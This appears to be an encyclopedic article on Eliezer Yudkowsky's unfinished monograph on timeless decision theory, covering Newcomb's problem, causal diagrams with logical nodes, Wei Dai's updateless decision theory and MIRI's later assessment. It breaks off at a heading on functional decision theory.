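# Yudkowsky's unfinished monograph on timeless decision theory and the theories that replaced it

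## What the monograph set out to solve

*Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a monograph by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a theory of the same name (TDT) to replace the two that had divided decision theory for decades. Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. The monograph's publisher was the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The monograph doesn't include the formal algorithm it promises, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced TDT with functional decision theory.

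Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can improve themselves leave human intelligence far behind. A machine that rewrites its own code can also rewrite the part that makes its decisions. If it expects to do better with another decision procedure, it will install one, and its designers' conclusions about the old procedure will no longer apply. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a representative of the institute said that a main question was how to build something that keeps modifying its source code while holding to one overall goal. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, had already called the dominant academic theory "a wash" for theorising about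 self-modifying machines. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists the monograph among its foundational publications on AI risk.

Self-modification also raises the harder problem of how an agent can make sure that changing its own decision mechanism will not leave it worse off. *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems, treats that problem separately from the task of fixing the bugs in TDT. The monograph addresses the narrower question of which procedure an agent would have no reason to replace.

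### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, measured by expected utility conditional on doing it. In symbols, where u(x) is the utility of outcome x:

EDT: value of act a = Σ u(x) · p(x | a)

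CDT: value of act a = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose mathematics of causal diagrams Yudkowsky adopts. The first expression is the probability of x given that we observe the agent doing a. The second is the probability of x if the act were set to a from outside, cut off from its usual causes. Seeing a wet pavement makes it more likely that it has rained, but pouring water on it does not.

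The two rules agree on most choices but disagree in Newcomblike problems, where the outcome depends on, or is correlated with, how the agent decides and not only on what the act causes. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A Predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes, a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expected the player to take only box B, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. After the Predictor leaves, the player takes either box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

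One-boxers argue that everyone who took only box B left with a million dollars and everyone who took both left with a thousand, so a proof that two-boxing is rational just makes its author poorer. Two-boxers reply that nothing the player does now can alter the probability that box B is full. If that probability is q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is more for any q. They admit that one-boxers end up richer, but say the Predictor has chosen to pay people for being irrational, much as it might pay people for believing that the sky is green. EDT agents one-box because doing so is strong evidence that box B is full, while CDT agents take both.

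Newcomb's problem looks bad for CDT. Philosophers usually call the matching embarrassment for EDT Solomon's problem, after a version about King Solomon, but Yudkowsky tells it with chewing gum. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who do not. A second study then turns up a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Sorted by gene, the death rates are these:

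| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

In both rows the gum helps, because chewing it kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. Chewers die more often only because most of them have the gene. (The two studies do not quite fit together: no mixture of 89% and 8% gives 90%, and none of 99% and 11% gives 10%. The argument does not depend on it.)

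To see how EDT goes wrong, suppose that half the population chews gum, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of everyone else have the gene. Then about 85% of chewers die young, compared with about 15% of the rest. An EDT agent with only these figures compares the two rates and doesn't chew. It gives up the protection gum provides to avoid evidence that it has the gene, even though chewing doesn't change its genes. A CDT agent holds its chance of having the gene at 50% whether or not it chews. It calculates a 48.5% chance of dying young with gum and 55% without, so it chews.

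Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent that notices a craving for gum already has evidence that it has the gene, and chewing adds no further evidence, so an EDT agent can chew. But Eells went on to argue that an EDT agent that reasons this way will also two-box, and Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which an agent chews the gum and takes only one box.

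Two more cases complete his list. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. CDT agents defect, even against an exact copy of themselves. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers a lift in return for $100, to be paid in town. A selfish CDT agent knows that once in town it will have no reason to pay. The driver sees this in its face and leaves it in the desert.

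### Yudkowsky's demands on a better theory

The first demand is that an agent should never need to precommit, or bind itself in advance to a choice it would not make when the time came. CDT fails this demand because a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the Predictor examined it, since doing so causes the Predictor to fill box B. Without that commitment, the same agent takes both boxes once the Predictor has left. In the gum problem, a CDT agent has no reason to precommit, because it gains nothing by swearing off gum beforehand. This difference is Yudkowsky's preliminary answer to Nozick, who had asked one-boxers what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from Solomon's.

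EDT fails the same test in Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda problem. Subjects drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, without knowing which. The Chocolate Soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 after the study. The Vanilla Soda gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns them nothing. They then choose an ice cream, and choosing vanilla pays an extra $1,000. Of those who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda. An EDT agent therefore calculates an expected payoff of $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla, and chooses chocolate. If asked before the sodas were handed out, the same agent would have committed to vanilla, because a choice made that early is no evidence about which soda it will get.

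Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not seen Newcomb's problem before. Three of them one-boxed, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first answering chocolate. The sample is small, but it shows that a person can one-box without following EDT. Decision theorists had tended to assume that one-boxers were following it.

A CDT theorist can fairly object that the CDT agent never changes its preferences. Deciding early to one-box causes the million to appear and deciding late does not, so these are different choices. Yudkowsky replies that only outcomes should count, and that people who resolve beforehand to one-box receive the same money as people who one-box on the spot. He concedes that the whole disagreement stems from this premise and that a two-boxer need not accept it.

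His other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose that in 10% of games the Predictor fills box B after seeing the agent's choice. A CDT agent who does not know which kind of game it is in will one-box, because a 10% chance of causing a million dollars is worth more than a guaranteed $1,000. A friend then offers to tell the agent, before the Predictor moves, which kind of game it is in. There is a 90% chance the friend will say that the Predictor moves first, in which case the agent will two-box and get $1,000. So the agent should pay its friend not to tell it. Yudkowsky considers it a terrible sign in a decision theory when agents pay to avoid true and relevant information.

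The second demand is reflective consistency, which means that the agent should not want to replace its decision procedure with another. Yudkowsky uses a deliberately silly case to show that this demand needs a restriction. A superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, and it reads your mind to check that you are not weighing consequences. Anyone who could rewrite themselves to decide alphabetically would do so, but this is no argument for deciding that way, because the superintelligence is prejudiced in favour of one way of thinking.

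He therefore counts failure against an agent only on decision-determined problems, in which the payoffs depend only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. The mechanism that sets the payoffs may not refer at any step to the agent's genes, beliefs or method. It may refer to the agent's choice in any decision the agent actually faces, past or future. Newcomb's problem qualifies, provided the Predictor treats all one-boxers alike. (Nozick's original did not, because his Predictor left box B empty for anyone it expected to flip a coin.) People with the CGTA gene who chew gum die younger on average than people who lack the gene and don't chew, but the gene causes the difference, so they have no reason to wish for a different decision procedure, though they may wish for different genes.

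The third demand follows from the restriction. On every decision-determined problem, the theory should get the best result that any agent could get.

CDT meets all three demands on a smaller class, the action-determined problems, whose mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky grants that no other kind of agent can beat CDT on these problems. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but Newcomb's problem is only decision-determined, because the Predictor responds to a choice the agent hasn't made yet.

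Yudkowsky uses Parfit's hitchhiker to answer the objection that the larger class of problems can be dismissed. The driver wants only $100 and has no interest in rewarding irrationality, and real people do guess better than chance what others will do. Yudkowsky admits that the case is not purely decision-determined, since some people may blush more easily than others or sincerely believe in promises they will break. But he claims that if a problem depends even slightly on what the agent will decide, CDT is no longer sure to be right.

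### Gloria

To show that somebody could meet these demands, Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria. Given a decision-determined problem that she fully understands, Gloria lists the decisions open to her, works out the expected payoff to agents who make each one, and makes the decision with the highest figure. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of player, and count utility in dollars:

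One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

So Gloria takes one box. She considers what happens to agents who decide in a given way, and decides in the way that turns out best. She doesn't need to believe that her action fills the box retroactively.

If the Predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r and two-boxing 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, so Gloria one-boxes whenever r is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. Below that she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would, but at an accuracy of 0.5001, for example, she calculates that two-boxing is worth $800 more than one-boxing, while a CDT agent calculates $1,000 more. Yudkowsky thinks such errors matter even when they are small, because many real choices are matters of degree. An agent deciding how much money to spend, for instance, could make a small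 error and spend slightly the wrong amount.

On Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would produce the same two sums. It differs from Gloria on the soda problem, where she eats vanilla, and on a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the player looks into box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000 too. Once the player has seen the million, taking the $1,000 gives no further evidence about it, so EDT and CDT agents both take the $1,000, and a good Predictor therefore leaves box B empty for nearly all of them. Gloria doesn't take the $1,000, so she usually finds the million in box B.

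Yudkowsky's main argument against CDT is that a CDT agent would choose to become like Gloria. Suppose a CDT agent expects to meet the Predictor tomorrow and can rewrite its code today. By CDT's own reasoning, leaving the code alone will cause the Predictor to foresee two-boxing, for a payoff of $1,000, while installing a rule to one-box will cause the Predictor to foresee one-boxing, for a payoff of $1,000,000. The agent therefore installs the rule. If it does not know which Newcomblike problem is coming, it can install a more general rule to do whatever Gloria would do on any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. The two already agree on action-determined problems, so the modified agent would decide as Gloria does on every decision-determined problem.

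The argument has limits, several of which Yudkowsky states. The agent must expect such problems and must not value CDT for its own sake. He also knew of no formal way to calculate the expected utility of one decision algorithm against another, so the argument works only for particular problems, one at a time. Timing matters most. Once the Predictor has examined a CDT agent, the agent considers it too late to gain anything by changing either its choice of boxes or its decision procedure. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday therefore has a reason, by its own standards, to act like Gloria with predictors who examine it after Monday, but not with a predictor who had finished by Sunday. Yudkowsky writes that the agent turns into Gloria entirely, though the monograph's abstract limits this to "a large class of problems". He does not say that he has proved CDT irrational; whether earning more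 shows a choice to be rational is a separate dispute.

Gloria is a specification of behaviour, not yet an algorithm. By definition she starts with a correct table of what happens to agents who make each possible decision, but her definition includes no method for building that table from ordinary knowledge of the world. She has no answer where her knowledge is incomplete or where something besides the decision affects the payoff, so she cannot advise the hitchhiker unless the driver is an ideal predictor. Yudkowsky writes that she is "not the general agent we seek". He wanted a procedure that would agree with her on the problems she can handle and with CDT on action-determined problems. He proposed that the agent choose as though it were setting the output of the abstract computation that its decision carries out.

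## How timeless decision theory works and where the monograph stops

An agent can choose as if it were setting the output of a computation only if its causal model includes that output. Yudkowsky introduces this idea with an example of two calculators that are both about to compute 678 × 987. One is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected both machines transistor by transistor, but you haven't done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

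A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. It assumes the Markov condition, that whatever the diagram leaves out affects each variable independently. So if two things share a cause but do not influence each other, someone who knows the cause fully learns nothing about one from seeing the other. Suppose someone rolls a die and sends sealed copies of the result to Mongolia and Neptune, where the recipient in each place adds a die roll of their own. The two sums are correlated, but once you know the number in the envelopes, you learn nothing about one sum from seeing the other.

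The calculators do not fit this pattern. You already know everything physical about them, so on an ordinary diagram the displays should be independent, with a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168. Yet you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 on that combination, because you are sure the displays will match. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display.

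The new node behaves like any other hidden cause. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky posted on the online forum Less Wrong in August 2009, gives an example in which three slightly unreliable calculators compute 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat the displays as evidence about the true product, just as we would treat three thermometer readings as evidence about the temperature. The node represents logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that numbers physically act on things.

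Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number, so it cannot have a probability. Yudkowsky replies with a choice between two gambles. In one you are shot if the product is 669186, and in the other you are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who can't multiply the numbers in time takes the first gamble, and so treats the product as if it had a probability.

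### The agent's decision as a node

Yudkowsky then treats a decision in the same way. Andy is a human mind running on a computer, so the Predictor can copy his thinking and rerun it exactly. Just after 7 a.m. the Predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills box B if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. An observer who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but couldn't work out what he would decide, would still expect him and the copy to choose alike. The observer's diagram therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from that node to Andy's choice and to the copy's choice, and from the copy's choice to box B. Yudkowsky calls this a timeless decision diagram.

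Up to this point the diagram is only a tool for prediction, and a causal decision theorist could use it to predict other people. TDT adds that Andy should use the same diagram when he is the one choosing. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has the rule as a formula, which in slightly tidier notation is:

Best act = argmax over A of Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

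A is an available act, O is a possible outcome, and U(O) is its utility. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and "argmax" picks the act with the highest total. The boxed arrow marks a counterfactual, in which the agent cuts the node for "this computation" off from its causes, sets it to A, and works out how probable O then is. "Rest of universe" covers everything else the agent knows, including the starting state of its own computation.

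"This computation" is the calculation the formula describes. Yudkowsky would write it with a "Gödelian diagonal", the logician Kurt Gödel's method for building a formula that refers to itself. The formula assumes an output instead of running itself to find one, so it doesn't call itself forever.

A CDT agent sets its physical act at 8 a.m. and holds the copy's choice and the contents of box B fixed. A TDT agent instead sets the node that determines both its act and the copy's choice. This leads Andy to take one box. If he sets the node to "one box", the copy takes one box, the Predictor fills box B, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", the copy takes both, box B stays empty, and Andy gets $1,000.

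In the gum problem, Yudkowsky asks how chewing gum and the CGTA gene could stay correlated, since a population of CDT agents would all start chewing as soon as the second study came out. He therefore imagines that people without the gene run an evidential algorithm, which avoids gum, and that people with the gene run a different one, which chews it. The gene affects both abscesses and which algorithm a person runs, but it does not affect what either algorithm outputs, and neither output affects who has the gene.

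Suppose a TDT agent in this population sets its output to "avoid gum". Everyone else who runs the same algorithm then avoids gum too, but nobody's genes change. The agent's probability of having the gene is therefore the same whichever output it considers. Gum helps with or without the gene, so the agent chews it. The same rule produces both of the answers Yudkowsky wanted because the diagram for Newcomb's problem has a path from the decision node to box B, while the diagram for the gum problem has none from the decision node to the gene.

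Yudkowsky defends the new cut by describing Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand games and correctly infers what is in box B from each player's choice. On his own turn, Bob treats his choice as if it had no causes and concludes that box B would be empty even if he took it alone. He is imagining that one computation has two different outputs, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

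Yudkowsky gives the two-boxer's answer to this. If an outside force unknown to the Predictor pressed the "one box" button for Bob, he would get nothing, as he calculated. Two-boxers think this is the proper way to imagine a different choice. No observation can settle the disagreement, because the two views differ only about choices that nobody made.

Yudkowsky also admits that TDT agents imagine impossible things. A fixed computation has only one output, so every other output the agent considers is logically impossible. He replies that the agent doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction in what he imagines. That distinction is real, but TDT still depends on logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Years later, researchers were still trying to define them.

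Yudkowsky also makes a more practical argument. Suppose the Predictor filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, so a CDT agent that doesn't know what it will choose believes there is a 63% chance that the box is full. The agent can also press a third button, which takes both boxes and stakes $100 on a bet that pays $500 if box B is full. It calculates an expected profit of $215 on the bet and presses the button. A reliable Predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent loses its $100. A CDT agent can avoid the loss only by predicting its own decision before making it. A TDT agent doesn't need to, because the payoff it calculates for each choice is what it would get by making that choice.

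The last part of the monograph deals with the feeling that nobody can control what is already settled. Martin Gardner had proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B holds a large, visible number, and the player wins the million if it is prime. The player can't tell whether it is, and the Predictor chose a prime only if it foresaw one-boxing. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that we can't change our own decisions either, since each only ever has one value. He proposes saying that decisions determine outcomes rather than change them. This removes one source of confusion, though a two-boxer can accept the new wording and still deny that the choice determines what is in box B.

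### What is missing from the text

The monograph's section on the decision procedure is about two pages long. Yudkowsky describes the core of the procedure in words and postpones the formal version "because of some significant extra steps I wish to add". He connects these steps with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, and wants to show first, with an example, why they are necessary. He goes through Newcomb's problem informally, turns to free will and determinism, and never returns to the algorithm or the extra steps.

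An act is ratifiable, in Jeffrey's sense, if it still looks best when you assume you have finally decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, if you have decided to take one box, you expect box B to be full, and taking both would pay $1,000 more, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you expect box B to be empty, and taking both is still better, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Yudkowsky can't have meant to adopt the test unchanged, because it would have reversed his answer to the problem. The monograph contains no hint of how he meant to alter it.

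Other promised parts are missing. In the long abstract, Yudkowsky says that he reviews the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows that TDT formalises "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that identical reasoners in identical positions should cooperate because they will all reach the same conclusion. But the Prisoner's Dilemma comes up only in passing, in a comparison with another game. The abstract also mentions presenting TDT as axioms, but the monograph has none. At one point Yudkowsky says that the next section will justify the theory's principles one by one, but that section introduces Pearl's diagrams instead.

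The analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma would have been short, at least for two copies of one agent. Setting the shared node determines both choices, so the copies either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky had given an informal version of this argument in July 2009.

One reader complained online that his early, 111-page copy of the monograph ended with a note that the manuscript had been cut off there, followed by a bibliography with a single entry. He later added that a cleaned-up copy was now available, with a fuller bibliography and no such note. The published version has a full list of references and nothing at the end to warn readers that it is incomplete.

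The monograph treats imperfect predictors only provisionally. If the Predictor runs an exact copy of Andy, or uses a shortcut that provably gives the same answer, one node represents both Andy's computation and the Predictor's. The young Gauss used such a shortcut when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 without going through them one at a time. But a realistic Predictor might only run versions of Andy in rooms of different colours and find that 999 in 1,000 take one box. For such cases Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He reasons that changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not the other way round.

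Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes the problem to the diagrams. They are built for chains of physical causes, where knowing the first link still leaves the last one uncertain. They are a poor fit for chains of proofs, where A implies B and B implies C, because knowing A settles everything after it. He considers combining the two kinds of chain efficiently to be beyond the monograph's scope. He also has no method for assigning probabilities to unsolved calculations, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being.

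These gaps matter because nearly all the difficulty in using the formula is in working out the counterfactual. Anyone with a correct diagram can calculate the best act, but the theory has no procedure for drawing the diagram. In a philosopher's puzzle, the story determines which arrows to draw. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists relations that Yudkowsky couldn't yet represent properly, including those between computations that are only loosely correlated, and those between a computation and others that it reasons about without simulating. He points out that CDT is no better off, since its defenders assume that the right counterfactuals are available. That is a fair reply to a causal decision theorist, but it is less useful to someone who wants to program a machine.

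### Problems beyond the theory's reach

In July 2009, a year before the monograph came out, Yudkowsky listed three problems for which he had no general theory. One is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must decide whether to pay because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

The economist Robin Hanson gave Yudkowsky another problem. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four who were left out half the pie between them, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six in the new group gain, so they vote to overturn the first deal. But now two of those with an eighth can join the four who have nothing and vote for a sixth each. Whatever the division, some majority can gain by voting for a different one. A commenter pointed out that game theorists already knew this as an "empty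 core" and didn't seem to have a good solution, so the problem is hardly specific to TDT.

The last item is more fundamental. Suppose an agent will cooperate only with an opponent that cooperates if and only if the agent does, and the opponent follows the same policy. Each choice then depends on how the other depends on it, which creates an infinite regress. Yudkowsky could stop the regress when the players' positions were symmetrical, by assuming that both would reach the same answer. Otherwise, TDT worked only where the other party's behaviour was a direct function of the agent's own choice, as with the Predictor and the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

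Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same discussions, illustrated this limit in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A superintelligence called Omega has a group of programs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. You submit a program to play against them, and they read its code. Each of Omega's programs is equally likely to face another TDT program or yours.

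Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. One of Omega's programs then works out its expected payoff:

Cooperate: ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5

Defect: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

The second line is so low because the other TDT programs run the same computation and would defect as well. Omega's programs therefore cooperate, and your CDT program earns 6. If you submit a TDT program instead, all the programs cooperate and yours earns 5.

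A TDT agent would also submit the CDT program and collect 6, so the submission itself is not a problem for TDT. The problem arises if the agent has to play in person and can rewrite itself first, because it would then turn itself into something that defects. Dai concluded that TDT lacks reflective consistency, one of Yudkowsky's main requirements for a decision theory.

Yudkowsky replied that the example falls outside the class of problems his claim covered. Omega's programs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, not just to what you decide. Defecting earns 6 for a CDT program, but if a TDT program defected, the others would too, and it would earn 1. The same decision has different payoffs for different algorithms, so the problem isn't decision-determined. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might do better to defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, which would remove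 the reason to submit one. That raised the question of who "goes first" when agents reason about each other, which he couldn't answer.

The reply is correct by the monograph's definition, but it means Yudkowsky could claim reflective consistency for TDT only where nobody else adjusts to the way the agent reasons. Programs that can read one another's code will often make such adjustments, and an institute that wanted a decision theory for AI had reason to care about those programs.

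### Why the formal theory never came

In 2009 Yudkowsky gave reasons for not writing the theory up in full. In July he said that a full account would take a long series of posts and was "not my current highest writing priority" unless someone let him do a PhD thesis on it. A commenter compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. In August, at the end of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky doubted that writing the book would be the best use of his time.

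He was franker in a later exchange with Dai and others, saying that he had no taste for publishing in journals or winning over prominent scholars and cared only about working things out. He expected critics to answer each success by asking for another. He also described a mathematical obstacle. His equation for the decision rule contained a black box that he hadn't finished formalising. He could explain in words how to add logical uncertainty to causal diagrams, but he didn't know how to do it with Pearl's rigour. He refused to cover the gap with Greek letters, and accused causal decision theorists of having done so.

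Yudkowsky maintained that a competent philosopher who had read the right books could reconstruct TDT from the August post. Dai answered that the post had given him an intuitive grasp of the theory and some ideas for research, but not enough detail to look for flaws. He thought a scientific description should be detailed enough for a reader to discover if the idea was wrong. Someone who got stuck reconstructing TDT could not tell whether the theory or their own work was at fault. Yudkowsky replied that he already knew of a couple of flaws, and that the post should take readers as far as he had got.

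Dai's objection also applies to the monograph, which is far longer but no more complete at the crucial point. The mathematical obstacle is therefore the most convincing of the explanations. Other priorities and a dislike of journals could have stopped Yudkowsky from writing anything, but he wrote more than a hundred pages, and most of what is missing from them is what he had said he couldn't formalise. This explanation is still an inference, because the only reason he gives in the monograph for the delay is his wish to add the steps related to ratifiability.

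Yudkowsky may also have stopped because something better had arrived. This explanation rests on the order of events, since he doesn't name updateless decision theory (UDT) in the monograph as a reason for leaving it unfinished. Dai had posted UDT, his own theory, on 13 August 2009, six days before Yudkowsky's summary of TDT. Yudkowsky wrote in that summary that Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might have solved one of his open problems. In the monograph, he accepts that a more general solution might one day replace the whole theory.

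## The successors and how MIRI judged them

Updateless decision theory appeared a year before the monograph. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) wrote that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, so he built his own theory, partly from ideas already circulating on Less Wrong. His theory, later named UDT, handles counterfactual mugging, one of the problems Yudkowsky had listed a month earlier as ones TDT could not solve.

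### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, a superintelligence known to be honest and good at predicting people, has flipped a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $1,000. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads, and Omega asks for the money. Yudkowsky credits this version to Vladimir Nesov.

Before the flip, the sums favour agreeing to pay:

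Pay on heads: ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Refuse on heads: $0

Once you know the coin came up heads, paying just loses you $1,000. Yudkowsky thought paying was still the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay, but an agent that follows TDT refuses.

The reason is the condition "rest of universe" at the end of TDT's formula. After the agent has seen the coin, that condition includes the fact that it landed heads, which no output of the agent can affect. Setting its output to "pay" still changes what Omega predicts, but the prediction matters only on tails, which the agent has ruled out. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the driver's offer depends on the agent's output, so an agent that imagines not paying can also imagine being left in the desert. Yudkowsky wanted a way to decide as if he didn't know how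 the coin had landed.

### Dai's algorithm

Dai's solution was to leave out the updating. His agent is a program, S. Its input X is a string containing everything it remembers and senses, and it has to return an output string Y. Its designers also give it a list of programs that describe ways the world might be, any of which may run S somewhere inside it, and a utility function over how those programs run. In the simplest case this comes down to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run. When S receives X, it works as follows:

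1. It takes each possible output Y in turn and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. A component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" estimates how all the programs would then run, and gives a probability to each possibility.
3. S uses these probabilities to calculate expected utility, and returns the Y with the highest total.

The supposition applies wherever S receives X, including inside a predictor's simulation, and to any other program logically equivalent to S. S never changes the probability it assigns to a world based on its observations. A world that doesn't depend on how S responds to X contributes the same amount whatever Y is, so S can ignore it.

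Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program with stakes of $100 and $10,000. On tails, the program runs a routine that predicts what S would return if told "heads". Returning "give $100" costs $100 on heads but raises the chance of a $10,000 prize on tails. The coin is fair, so S pays if its choice raises that chance by more than one percentage point. With Yudkowsky's figures, the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

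Dai uses an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. After any history of draws, the best answer is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is ½ at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same figures. UDT departs from ordinary updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else.

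UDT depends mainly on the mathematical intuition, but as McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai doesn't explain precisely how it works. He listed logical uncertainty and the translation of real preferences into preferences about programs as open problems. UDT therefore left much the same part unspecified as TDT had. But Dai had written out the surrounding steps, and within six months he found a fault in them.

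Dai described the fault in a post of February 2010. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or B without talking to the other, and they win a prize only if they pick differently. An obvious plan is for copy 1 to take A and copy 2 to take B, but the original algorithm looks only for the best response to the number it has seen. Copy 1 can't tell whether A or B is better without knowing what the algorithm returns on input 2, and copy 2 has the same problem. In a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts, Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy would "somehow fall out of" choosing the best local action.

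His repaired version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a mapping f is:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

E is a way the programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent finds the best mapping without using its input, then looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input. The copies have four possible mappings, two of which win. Because they run the same code, they break the tie in the same way and choose the same winning mapping. One commenter objected that the original UDT would also succeed with a suitable mathematical intuition. That is true, but somebody would have to supply an intuition that already favoured one of the winning mappings.

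### MIRI's first assessment

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as combining two insights. The first is policy selection, choosing a mapping from observations to acts, as UDT1.1 does. The second is to evaluate a choice by a logical counterfactual, asking what would follow if the agent's algorithm had a different output. They credit the second insight to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. They argue that policy selection has no disadvantage, because an agent can always choose the policy of responding to its observations in the usual way.

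Their blackmail cases show why an agent needs both. In one, a researcher has the source code of an AI that trades shares and can perfectly predict what the AI will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent would pay the $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, so the researcher releases it. An agent that used CDT to choose a policy instead of an act would choose a policy of refusing, and the researcher would leave it alone.

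In a harder version, the researcher predicts the AI's behavior from a copy of its original source code. Policy selection no longer helps a CDT agent, because its choice of policy has no causal effect on what the researcher finds in the old code. For the same reason, the agent wouldn't rewrite itself to fix this weakness. An agent refuses only if it treats its own decision and the researcher's prediction as results of the same algorithm.

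Soares and Fallenstein then describe two attempts to make UDT precise. The first uses a graph like Yudkowsky's, with a node for the agent's algorithm. Nobody knew how to draw such a graph from a detailed physical description of the world. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if it were written in another programming language or disguised. It would also have to represent an opponent that copies its choice only 80% of the time.

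The second attempt replaces the graph with proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. It doesn't have to locate copies of the agent, since the proofs account for them. But it needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so it can only serve as a definition of a good choice. It also doesn't work well where chance is involved.

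A UDT agent can also lose because it predicts too well. Suppose a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The human expects the agent to predict any choice correctly, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Yudkowsky's 2009 question about who "goes first" when agents reason about each other was still open.

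### Functional decision theory

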